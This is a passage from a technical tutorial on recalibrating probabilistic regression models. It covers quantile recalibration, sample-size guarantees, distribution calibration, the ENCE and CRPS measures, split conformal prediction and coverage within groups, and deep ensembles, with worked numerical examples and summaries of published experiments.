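2. For each u_i, compute the share of the n positions that are at most u_i.
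3. Fit a rising function R to these pairs. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression.
4. For every later input, replace F by R∘F, so that the probability of an outcome of at most y becomes R(F(y)).

With unlimited data, R(p) is the true frequency P(F_X(Y) ≤ p). If R is continuous and strictly rising, the corrected model is quantile calibrated, because

P(R(F_X(Y)) ≤ p) = P(F_X(Y) ≤ R⁻¹(p)) = R(R⁻¹(p)) = p

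Here are ten invented positions, with the share from step 2 below each:

| F(y) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The model's 80% interval runs from its 10% quantile to its 90% quantile, and only four of the ten outcomes fell inside. R reaches 0.1 at a position of 0.01 and 0.9 at 0.98, so the corrected 80% interval runs from the model's 1% quantile to its 98% quantile. For a normal forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the interval widens from about 87–113 to about 77–121. The median also moves from 100 to 98.7, because R reaches 0.5 at 0.45.

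The shares already rise with the positions, so isotonic regression leaves them unchanged. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) cites a proof of this. In practice, you only have to sort the positions.

R is a step function that already reaches 1 at a position of 0.99, so the corrected forecast gives no probability to outcomes above 123, the model's 99% quantile. The corrected forecast also has jumps instead of a density, so you can't compute its log loss, which for regression is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the outcome. Joining the points with straight lines gives a density, but in Dheur and Ben Taieb's tests this significantly worsened the log loss. A smooth curve improved calibration without worsening the log loss much.

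The algorithm can also produce distributions for a model that predicts only a single number μ(x). The error y − μ(x) then replaces the position, and R(e) is the share of errors in the calibration set that are at most e. This gives calibrated intervals, but they have the same width for every input. If the model also predicts a standard deviation σ(x), using (y − μ(x))/σ(x) instead makes the intervals wider where σ(x) is larger.

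### How many examples it takes

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the gap between an observed distribution function and the true one at all points at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted R differs from the true frequency by at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The corrected p-quantile is the point where the fitted R reaches p. The true frequency of outcomes below that point is therefore within ε of p, apart from a rounding error of at most 1/n. With 1,000 held-out examples, all quantiles are within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% probability. The margin is 43 points with the ten examples above, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 examples. An interval depends on two quantiles, so its coverage could be off by twice the margin.

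This formula is the same as Hoeffding's inequality for a single frequency, so correcting every quantile takes no more data than correcting one. Histogram binning needs far more data because it estimates a separate frequency for each bin, using only the examples in that bin. Quantile calibration is measured only over the whole population, so every example helps to estimate every quantile. A regression model can therefore have a distribution-free guarantee even though its outputs are continuous.

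The guarantee weakens if you correct only part of the distribution. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) applies the same inequality to a function that corrects the shape of the distribution above a chosen threshold. Only outcomes above the threshold count towards n, so if 100 of 1,000 outcomes exceed it, the margin is 13.6 points.

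Dheur and Ben Taieb prove a different guarantee by showing that the algorithm is almost a case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that produce prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage. If you divide by n + 1 instead of n in step 2, a new outcome falls below the corrected p-quantile with probability

⌈(n + 1)p⌉/(n + 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,000 examples and p = 0.9, this is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. The formula is exact if there are no ties, but it describes an average over calibration sets, whereas the 4.3 points apply to the set you have.

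With little data, the uncorrected version can miss its intended coverage. The corrected interval in the example runs from the lowest to the ninth-lowest of ten positions. By a similar calculation, an interval chosen this way contains a new outcome with probability 8/11, or 73%, instead of 80%.

Both guarantees assume that the calibration examples are independent draws from the same distribution as later cases.

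### The experiments of 2018

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets from the public UCI repository, each with between 194 and 8,192 examples. They used a quarter of each dataset for testing and averaged the results over five random splits. They applied the method to Bayesian linear regression and to a small neural network with *dropout*, which randomly switches off units. Running such a network repeatedly on the same input gives varying answers, whose mean and variance define a bell curve.

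Their calibration error compares each level p with the share of test outcomes below the predicted p-quantile, and adds up the squared gaps:

| Dataset | Linear, before | Linear, after | Network, before | Network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| auto | 0.175 | 0.029 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| crime | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| kinematics | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
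| stocks | 0.163 | 0.052 | 0.183 | 0.024 |
| cpu | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.065 |
| bank | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.057 |
| wine | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.028 |

All eight networks improved, and their average error fell from 0.12 to 0.03. With ten levels, as in the paper's plots, this means the typical gap fell from about 11 percentage points to about 5.5. Two of the eight linear models (mpg and bank) got slightly worse. The paper gives no margins of error, and some of the test sets were tiny. The smallest had about 48 examples, and on a set that size even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected error of about 0.03.

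The recalibrated network also had a lower error on every dataset than both a deep ensemble of five networks and a version of dropout that learns its own rate. Kuleshov and colleagues didn't recalibrate either of those methods, so the result is better evidence that recalibration helps than that ensembles are weak.

They also tried a larger network that estimates the distance to each pixel in a photograph. Recalibration lowered its calibration error from 0.055 to 0.024 and left its accuracy unchanged.

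The last experiment simulated a shop's inventory. A recurrent network predicted daily sales of one perishable grocery item, and a planning program used the forecasts to decide how much to order. Items cost $1.29, sold for $1.99 and spoiled after five days. The average profit over four stores was $61,690 with the recalibrated network, 1.3% more than with a deep ensemble ($60,894) and 2.7% more than with the other version of dropout ($60,082). The comparison doesn't include the same network without recalibration, so it isn't clear how much of the profit was due to the correction.

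### Fitting the correction on the training data

Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting R on separate data, but in their experiments they fitted it on the training set and reported no significant overfitting.

As with classifiers, fitting the recalibration map R on the training set is unsafe whenever the model fits its training examples more closely than new ones. Suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of 5 on the training set and 10 on new data, and it predicts a standard deviation of 5. The training outcomes are then spread evenly across the quantiles of the predicted distributions, so R changes nothing. On new data, the 80% interval contains only 48% of outcomes.

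The risk is smaller for a linear model with few inputs or a small, strongly regularized network. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, tested the same two kinds of model on ten datasets and got mostly similar results whether they fitted R on the training data or on held-out data. The dropout network on 2,930 house sales was an exception. Fitting R on the training data raised its average calibration error across five price ranges from 0.087 to 0.098, while fitting it on held-out data lowered the error from 0.051 to 0.027. The uncorrected errors varied a lot between random splits, but the direction of these changes is consistent with overfitting.

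If data are scarce, Kuleshov and colleagues suggest rotating the held-out data, as with scaling methods, so that each of several models is recalibrated on the part it wasn't trained on.

### Later tests

Wessel and Allen's results support the 2018 findings. Recalibration lowered the overall calibration error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, even though they fitted R on the training data in their main experiment.

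They also recalibrated a neural network that forecasts German electricity prices. It was already well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.0009. They scored its forecasts with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), a proper scoring rule that adds up the Brier scores of the forecasts "the outcome will be at most t" over all values of t. Recalibration reduced the calibration error to 0.0008 but raised the CRPS from 2.65 to 2.67, which is slightly worse.

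Dheur and Ben Taieb compared post-hoc corrections with penalties for miscalibration during training, using 57 tabular datasets and three types of neural network. The post-hoc corrections gave significantly better calibration for all three types, but a worse CRPS than the penalties for two of them. The CRPS was worse partly because Dheur and Ben Taieb allowed only penalties that raised the CRPS on the validation set by at most 10%.

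Forecasts over time are harder to recalibrate because the future may differ from the calibration data. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applied isotonic recalibration to 14 large pretrained forecasting models. In one case, on Seattle traffic data, it raised the coverage of a 90% interval from 77% to 91%. On average, the calibration error fell by 37% when R was fitted to the earliest fifth of the data, but by 67% when it was fitted to examples drawn at random from the whole period. The badly calibrated models improved the most.

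That error pools near and distant forecasts. When the researchers measured it separately for each number of steps ahead, it fell by only 19%. A single R can't widen the intervals for tomorrow and narrow those for next week if both start at the same level.

### Correcting each forecast differently

In *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022) let the correction depend on the forecast. They aim for *distribution calibration*, which requires that the outcomes for all inputs with the same predicted distribution follow that distribution. This property implies quantile calibration.

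Suppose a network predicts a standard deviation of 5 for half of its inputs, where the correct value is 10, and 20 for the other half, where 20 is correct. The original method applies the same R to both groups:

| | Predicted 5, true 10 | Predicted 20, true 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval with a single R | ± 9.5 | ± 38 |
| Its actual coverage | 66% | 94% |
| 80% interval with distribution calibration | ± 12.8 | ± 25.6 |
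| Its actual coverage | 80% | 80% |

With a single R, coverage averages 80% but is wrong in each group. Distribution calibration corrects the coverage in both groups, and here it also makes the intervals narrower on average.

To achieve it, Kuleshov and Deshpande train a second, small neural network:

1. Describe each forecast for the calibration set by nine of its quantiles, from 10% to 90%.
2. Give the small network these nine numbers and a level τ, and let it output a corrected τ-quantile q.
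3. Train it on many levels by minimizing the *check score*, which is τ(y − q) if the outcome y is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

At τ = 0.9, an outcome one unit above q adds nine times as much to the score as an outcome one unit below it. The expected score is therefore lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below q.

Their guarantee relies on splitting the expected loss, as with the Brier score, into the calibration error and a remainder that can't be lower than the loss of the best possible correction. If the small network comes within δ of that best loss, its calibration error is at most δ, and its loss exceeds the original model's by at most δ. But nobody knows δ in advance, and the network has to learn a much more complicated function than R from the same held-out examples, of which Kuleshov and Deshpande had at most 500.

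The tests covered linear models, dropout networks and deep ensembles on eight UCI datasets each. The new method had a lower check score than the 2018 method in 21 of the 24 cases and tied in one. It did worse in the other two, substantially so for the dropout network on the cpu data, where it scored 31.3 against 28.6. The ensemble results are odd because averaging five networks was far less accurate than using one. On the mpg data, the ensemble's mean error was 7.66, compared with 2.73 for a single dropout network.

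A lower check score can also come from more accurate predictions, without better calibration. For the linear model on the yacht data, the score fell from 2.43 to 0.35 while the mean error fell from 6.17 to 0.90. The small network had evidently learned to correct the linear model's predictions as well as their uncertainty.

Wessel and Allen measured calibration directly and found that the 2018 method had the lower overall calibration error in 18 of their 20 combinations. The newer method was better in all 20 when they measured calibration within five ranges of the outcome. The simple R is the better choice if you need only average coverage, and it comes with a bound. The newer method is worth trying if the errors differ between forecasts and you have enough held-out data to check the result.

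### Training through the correction

In the methods so far, the network doesn't know during training that a correction will follow. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, include R in the training loop:

1. For each batch of 512 training examples, compute the positions F(y).
2. Fit a smooth R to these positions.
3. Update the network to lower the log loss of the corrected forecast R∘F.
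4. After training, discard the last R and fit a new one on a separate calibration set.

By the chain rule, the corrected density at y is f(y) · r(F(y)), where f is the network's own density and r is the slope of R. The loss for one example is therefore

−log f(y) − log r(F(y))

The slope is steep where many positions lie close together, so the second term rewards the network for bunching its positions. This makes the uncorrected network less calibrated, and R then spreads the positions out again. Such a network therefore always needs its correction. Step 4 is necessary because an R fitted on the training batches has no guarantee.

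Dheur and Ben Taieb tested the method on the same 57 datasets, with networks that predict a mixture of three bell curves. Its log loss was significantly lower than that of ordinary recalibration, and lower than that of an uncorrected network also trained on the calibration examples, again significantly. Its calibration error was about the same as with ordinary recalibration, as expected, since both methods end with the same step. The CRPS didn't differ significantly.

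Replacing the positions in R with freely learned parameters, fitting R only once at the start, and updating the network as if R were fixed each gave a worse log loss, so the gain doesn't come simply from adding a flexible function to the network. The improvement was largest for networks that predicted a single bell curve, which is often the wrong shape.

Training took nearly twice as long per batch, although the added time doesn't grow with the size of the network. If you have already trained a network, the 2018 method gives the same calibration without retraining.

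## Checking a regression model beyond average coverage

Quantile calibration averages over all inputs, so a quantile-calibrated model can still give intervals that are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of all inputs and 3 for the other half. A model predicts the mean correctly but uses the overall noise distribution for every input. Its 90% interval is about ±3.85, which contains nearly 100% of outcomes in the low-noise half and 80% in the high-noise half. These average to 90%, and the same holds at every other level, so the model is perfectly quantile calibrated. Yet someone who uses it only on high-noise inputs will find 20% of outcomes outside the 90% interval, instead of 10%.

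### Random uncertainties that pass

The stated uncertainty can also vary from input to input without containing any information. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. Every outcome y comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each input, the model draws a random number z from the same distribution and states a Cauchy distribution with scale |z|, whose middle 50% runs from −|z| to |z|. The ratio of two independent draws from this normal distribution follows a Cauchy distribution, so the positions F(y) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is quantile calibrated without any correction. But when the scale is 0.1, the 50% interval contains 8% of outcomes, and when it is 2, the interval contains 95%.

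They then tried this with a trained network on 50,000 artificial examples whose true standard deviations lay between 0.1 and 1. They replaced the network's uncertainty with random numbers between 1 and 10 and applied quantile recalibration using 6,000 separate examples. Predicted and observed frequencies then agreed almost perfectly, although the stated standard deviations were unrelated to the true ones. The same happened with an object detector whose uncertainty outputs they had left untrained.

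The recalibrated intervals have the right coverage on average, but the objection matters to people who rely on the uncertainty of individual predictions, such as designers of self-driving cars.

### Comparing predicted variance with squared error

Levi and colleagues propose a definition that looks separately at each level of stated uncertainty:

E[(Y − μ(X))² | σ(X) = s] = s² for every s

Among inputs with a predicted standard deviation of 5, the average squared error should be 25. To check this on a test set:

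1. Sort the examples by predicted standard deviation and divide them into N bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, compute the root of the mean predicted variance (RMV) and the root of the mean squared error (RMSE).
3. Average the relative gaps. The result is the *expected normalized calibration error*, or ENCE:

ENCE = (1/N) · Σ_j |RMV_j − RMSE_j| / RMV_j

Plotting RMSE against RMV gives a reliability diagram for regression.

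Suppose, with the same two noise levels, that a network outputs a standard deviation of 1 or 3 at random. Each bin then contains equal numbers of low-noise and high-noise inputs, so its RMSE is √((1 + 9)/2) = 2.24. The ENCE is (1.24/1 + 0.76/3)/2 = 0.75, which exposes the random uncertainties.

The model with one distribution for every input has an ENCE of zero, since its stated variance of 5 equals its mean squared error. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the predicted σ values divided by their mean. It is zero for this model. But a high value isn't a good sign by itself, because random numbers between 1 and 10 have a coefficient of about 0.47, higher than that of any output of the trained detector in the experiment below.

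Their correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor s, chosen to minimize the log loss on the calibration set. For normal distributions the solution is

s² = (1/n) · Σ_i (y_i − μ_i)²/σ_i²

This is the counterpart of temperature scaling, and it leaves the predicted means unchanged. If the errors are normal, 200 calibration examples determine s with a standard error of about 5%.

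Levi and colleagues trained an object detector on general photographs, then corrected it with about 6,000 images of road scenes and tested it on about 1,500 more. The detector predicts four numbers for the box around each object:

| | ENCE before | One factor | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
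| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Quantile recalibration did about as well as the single factor, even on the measure designed to replace its own check. Its weakness is that this check can't distinguish informative uncertainty from random uncertainty. The algorithm works if the network's uncertainties are informative to begin with.

### What variances miss

A correct variance gives correct intervals only if the shape of the distribution is also correct. Suppose a model predicts normal distributions with the right variance, but the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The ENCE is zero, and the 90% interval happens to be right. But the 50% interval contains 61% of outcomes, and 2.6% of outcomes fall outside the 99% interval instead of 1%.

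The check can also miss a constant bias. If predictions are always 3 below the true mean and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, so a stated standard deviation of 5 passes. But almost all the outcomes outside the 90% interval lie above it.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that the ENCE is also sensitive to outliers, because it uses squared errors. In a bin of 100 examples with a stated standard deviation of 1, a single error of 10 raises the RMSE from 1 to 1.41 but changes the observed coverage by at most one percentage point.

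### Distribution calibration

Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, introduced distribution calibration, the property that Kuleshov and Deshpande later aimed for. With F_X as the forecast for input X, it requires

P(Y ≤ y | F_X = F) = F(y) for every y and every F

This corresponds to full calibration of a classifier. It implies quantile calibration because, for each F, outcomes fall below the predicted p-quantile with probability p, so the average over all forecasts is also p. It also implies the variance condition of Levi and colleagues, if the variances exist. The reverse doesn't hold, as the Cauchy example shows.

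A network rarely predicts exactly the same distribution twice, so each forecast usually has only one outcome. Song and colleagues' method, GP-Beta, therefore pools outcomes from similar forecasts. It corrects F(y) with the three-parameter curve of beta calibration, but the parameters vary with the predicted mean and variance. A Gaussian process, a model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, learns how they vary.

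An artificial test used 360 points scattered around two diverging straight lines. A linear regression ran between the lines and predicted a single normal distribution at each input. Quantile recalibration hardly changed these predictions because they were already roughly calibrated on average. GP-Beta recovered the two peaks in the data's distribution.

On each of six public datasets, GP-Beta gave dropout networks a lower log loss than quantile recalibration. The comparison somewhat favors GP-Beta, because quantile recalibration produced step functions, which make the log loss erratic. In one case with a different base model, where about half the outcomes were exactly zero, quantile recalibration scored extremely well, probably because a step landed near zero. Some of GP-Beta's gain also came from better predictions. On the airfoil data, the network's mean squared error fell from 1,032 to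 about 63.

A model that predicts the overall distribution of outcomes for every input passes even distribution calibration, because the outcomes do follow that distribution. Detecting this flaw requires measuring sharpness as well.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS, the proper scoring rule from the previous section, compares the predicted distribution function with a step from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome:

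CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

It is in the same units as the outcome, and lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, it equals the absolute error. For a normal forecast, with z = (y − μ)/σ, the integral is

σ · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

Its expected value splits like the Brier score. If Q is the true distribution of outcomes among inputs with forecast F, Kuleshov and Deshpande give the two parts as

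∫ (F(t) − Q(t))² dt + ∫ Q(t)(1 − Q(t)) dt

The first part is the calibration error, which is zero under distribution calibration. The second is the refinement error, which is lower when the distributions Q are narrower.

Here are the expected results for the two noise levels:

| Stated uncertainty | ENCE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct standard deviation, 1 or 3 | 0 | 1.13 |
| One distribution for every input | 0 | 1.19 |
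| 1 or 3 at random | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| 1 or 3 at random, times the best factor (1.67) | 0.45 | 1.37 |

The CRPS ranks the correct model ahead of the model with one distribution, which the ENCE can't do. In the last row, scaling improves the ENCE but worsens the CRPS. The scaling factor is chosen to minimize the log loss, which rises with the square of the error, so it widens every forecast, which reduces a few very large penalties. For large errors, the CRPS rises only in proportion to the error, and here the extra width adds more to the score than it removes.

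### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees the coverage of an interval whatever the shape of the errors. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the version with a separate calibration set, *split conformal prediction*:

1. Train any model μ on the training set and freeze it.
2. Compute the absolute error |y_i − μ(x_i)| for each of the n calibration examples.
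3. For a coverage of 1 − α, set k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and let q be the k-th smallest error.
4. For every later input, output the interval μ(x) ± q.

With 19 calibration examples and a target of 90%, k is 18, so q is the second-largest error. With fewer than nine examples, k exceeds n and the interval has to be infinite.

If all the examples are exchangeable, the new outcome lies in the interval with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 when it is ranked with the n old ones, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model's intervals are wide.

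The coverage probability is an average over calibration sets. For a single calibration set of 100 examples, the true coverage of a 90% interval typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

Other scores can replace the absolute error. Dividing the error by the predicted σ(x) gives intervals μ(x) ± q·σ(x), which are wider where the model is less certain. This resembles Levi and colleagues' single factor, except that q comes from a quantile of the scaled errors instead of their variance. The intervals therefore have the right average coverage whatever the shape of the error distribution, but each coverage level needs its own q. *Conformalized quantile regression* uses a network that predicts quantiles and shifts each predicted quantile by a constant.

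Using the position F(y) as the conformal score gives quantile recalibration. For the p-quantile, the conformal method takes the k-th smallest calibration position, with k = ⌈(n + 1)p⌉, and outputs the point where the new forecast reaches that position. This is the version of recalibration by Dheur and Ben Taieb that divides by n + 1. With the ten positions in the previous section, the usual map puts the 80% quantile at the eighth-smallest position, 0.95, which covers a new outcome with probability 8/11 = 73%. The conformal version uses the ninth, 0.98, which covers it with probability 9/11 = 82%.

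### Coverage within groups

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. With a constant width, the model at the start of this section would get the same interval of ±3.85, and coverage in the high-noise half would still be 80%. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are always wrong for patients under 25. The guarantee can still hold if the intervals for older patients are right often enough.

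In real data, intervals with the right average coverage often cover too few outcomes in part of the prediction range. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) divided the predictions for five datasets into quarters by predicted value. Constant-width conformal intervals with a target of 90% had roughly the right coverage overall, but fell short by 6 to 17 percentage points in the top quarter. Methods that adapt the width don't always solve this. On one dataset, conformalized quantile regression covered 92% of all outcomes but only 80% in the top quarter.

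A direct remedy is to run the conformal method separately in each group, which gives each group its own guarantee. This kept the top quarter within three points of the target on all five datasets. It makes intervals wider where the errors are large, and each group has fewer calibration examples. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) measured the cost for one application:

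| Method | Mean width (MPa) | Width for the strongest quarter (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Width scaled to each input | 95.0 | 169.5 |
| Separate fit per quarter | 106.5 | 200.5 |

Coverage across the quarters ranged from 76% to 98% with constant-width intervals and from 92% to 94% with separate fits. Scaling the widths also corrected most of the imbalance, and made the intervals slightly shorter on average than the constant-width ones.

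### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Separate fits work for a few groups chosen in advance. Ideally, the interval would have 90% coverage at every single input, but Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when the inputs are continuous. The idea is as follows:

1. Suppose a method had this guarantee. Take any distribution and any input x.
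2. Change the distribution only in a tiny region around x, so that the outcomes there are spread evenly over a range of length L.
3. If the region is small enough, a data set of any given size will almost certainly contain no examples from it. The method then sees the same data as before the change and outputs the same interval at x.
4. After the change, the interval has to cover 90% of the range, so its average length must be about 0.9L or more. Since L can be as large as you like, the expected length is infinite.

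Nearby inputs in real data usually have similar noise. Methods that assume this can approach the right coverage at every input as the dataset grows, but they may not if the assumption is wrong.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Using 99.5% intervals for everyone achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 0.5/10 = 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. Useful guarantees are possible only for a restricted collection of groups, such as patients similar to a given patient.

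### Searching for uneven coverage

You can still test whether a particular model's coverage is uneven. Comparing groups is the obvious way, but the result depends on which groups you choose, and each one needs many examples. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn the search over to a classifier:

1. For each test example, set Z = 1 if the outcome is inside the interval and Z = 0 otherwise.
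2. Train a classifier h to predict Z from the input x on part of the test set.
3. On the rest, compute the average of sign(h(x) − (1 − α)) · (Z − (1 − α)), and rotate the parts so that every example is used once.

If coverage is 1 − α at every input, the expected result is zero or less for any classifier fitted on other examples. A clearly positive result therefore shows that coverage is uneven. The expected result is also a lower bound on the mean distance between the true coverage and the target. This is the same idea as V-ECE in the section on measurement.

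For the model at the start, a classifier that separates the two halves gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The model passes the quantile, variance and distribution checks, which use only forecasts and outcomes, but this test detects the problem because it also uses the inputs. As with V-ECE, a low result is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Comparing methods and measures

In 2023, Dheur and Ben Taieb compared calibration methods for neural regression on 57 datasets, the largest such comparison at the time. They found that adding a training penalty to a post-hoc correction didn't significantly improve calibration and tended to worsen the CRPS. For networks that predict quantiles, conformalized quantile regression beat the penalties on both calibration and CRPS. Their calibration measure was average quantile calibration, so the results don't show whether the methods were reliable within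 groups.

*Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026), a smaller comparison, also checked coverage within groups. All the conformal methods it tested came close to 90% coverage overall on six datasets. When the researchers split the abalone dataset into four groups of similar inputs, distributional conformal prediction, which is related to quantile recalibration, stayed near 90% in each group. Their proposed method did too, and its intervals were shorter.

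Whether a correction appears to help can depend on the measure used. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) applied four corrections, including quantile recalibration, variance scaling and GP-Beta, to models for 16 real datasets. For nearly every dataset and correction, at least one measure improved by more than 3% while another got worse by more than 3%.

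To find out which measures to trust, one study simulated predictions with known uncertainty and then distorted them, for example by shrinking every standard deviation by 10%. The ENCE was among the most reliable measures for detecting the distortion, and the study recommends it. The CRPS usually missed the distortion.

Two features of the test put the CRPS at a disadvantage. Wibbeke and colleagues counted only changes above 3%, but understating the standard deviation of a normal forecast by 10% raises its expected CRPS by only 0.3%. They also counted it as a mistake that the CRPS sometimes improved when they multiplied all predictions by 0.9. But they had simulated each prediction by adding noise to the true value, and shrinking such a prediction brings it closer to the truth on average if the true value is less than about 4.4 standard deviations from zero, so some of those improvements may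 have been real. The test also hides the main weakness of the ENCE, because the simulated errors were normally distributed.

Their results became stable with at least 500 to 1,000 examples, or roughly 100 per bin. Even then, a perfectly calibrated model with normal errors has an ENCE of about 0.06 by chance. The simulation from the check for classifiers, with outcomes drawn from the predicted distributions, can be used to estimate how much of a measured value is noise.

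## Building a deep ensemble

The corrections in the previous sections leave a trained network unchanged and adjust its outputs. A *deep ensemble* changes the model itself. You train several networks separately and average their predicted distributions. People had combined networks for decades to make predictions more accurate. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed doing it to get better uncertainty estimates:

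1. Choose a network that outputs a distribution, and train it with a proper scoring rule as the loss. For classes this can be the ordinary log loss, and for regression the Gaussian log-likelihood loss.
2. Make M copies with different random starting weights. They suggest M = 5.
3. Train each copy on the whole training set, shuffled differently each time.
4. For a new input, average the M predicted distributions with equal weights.

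The networks don't interact, so they can train in parallel.

An optional extra is *adversarial training*. For each training example x, it adds a second example with the same label,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

which moves every input value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The step ε is 1% of that value's range. This should smooth the predictions around the training examples. It helped on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at every ensemble size. On the house numbers of SVHN it helped a single network slightly but mattered less as the ensemble grew, and on regression tasks it made no significant difference.

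### Why not resample the data?

Ensembles of decision trees usually train each tree on its own random sample, made by drawing N times with replacement from N examples. The probability of never drawing a given example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, so each tree is trained on only about 63% of the examples. Resampling is useful if training would otherwise produce the same model every time.

Neural networks trained on the same data already differ without resampling, because their loss has many minima, and the random initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one a network reaches. Resampling with replacement would therefore remove over a third of the distinct examples from each network's training set to create differences that exist anyway. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried it, the results got worse.

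### The mean and variance of the average

In regression, the average of M bell curves is a mixture, which can have several peaks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance:

μ\* = (1/M) · Σ μ_m

σ\*² = (1/M) · Σ σ_m² + (1/M) · Σ (μ_m − μ\*)²

Suppose five networks predict means of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 15, each with a variance of 4. The ensemble's mean is 11. The squared distances of the five means from 11 are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 16, which average 4.4. The total variance is therefore 4 + 4.4 = 8.4, and the ensemble's standard deviation is 2.9, compared with 2 for each network.

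Nearly all of this disagreement comes from the network that predicted 15. Without it, the disagreement term would be 0.5 instead of 4.4, so five networks give only a rough idea of how much training runs differ. The normal approximation also doesn't capture the mixture's lopsided shape. The approximation's 90% interval runs from 6.2 to 15.8, but the mixture puts 7% of its probability above that range and 3% below it.

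### Noise and ignorance

People usually read the two parts of the variance as two kinds of uncertainty. The networks' own variances, 4 in the example, represent *aleatoric* uncertainty, the noise in the outcomes that more training data would not remove. The disagreement between the networks, 4.4 in the example, represents *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance about the right prediction and should shrink with more data. If this reading is correct, collecting more examples would help where the networks disagree.

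A similar split works for classifiers. Two networks that both give a class 50% have the same average as two that give it 90% and 10%, but only the second pair disagrees. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variation can fall into either part depending on the model and its inputs. For example, differences in house prices between streets are noise when the street isn't an input, but the model can learn them when it is. Networks with the same design and training data can also make the same mistake, in which case their predictions agree even though they are wrong.

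In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement between networks measures ignorance, using 13 ensembles of image classifiers. If it does, disagreement should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when the individual networks are equally uncertain about both. Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images overall, but among images with the same average uncertainty per network, the difference was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added little information about unfamiliarity beyond the networks' own uncertainty, and Abe and colleagues advise caution in using it to separate sources of uncertainty.

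Regression may be different, because a network's predicted variance doesn't have to rise when its predicted mean becomes inaccurate. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on California house prices. Including unusual houses in the test set raised the disagreement between the networks from 0.001 to 0.386, while their predicted variance rose only from 0.010 to 0.031.

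### How much each extra network helps

The Brier score of the averaged prediction exactly equals the members' mean Brier score minus the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. If the two networks give a class 90% and 10% and the class occurs, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The averaged prediction of 50% scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the variance, 0.16 for each of the two classes. An ensemble can therefore never score worse than its members on average, though it can score worse than the best of them.

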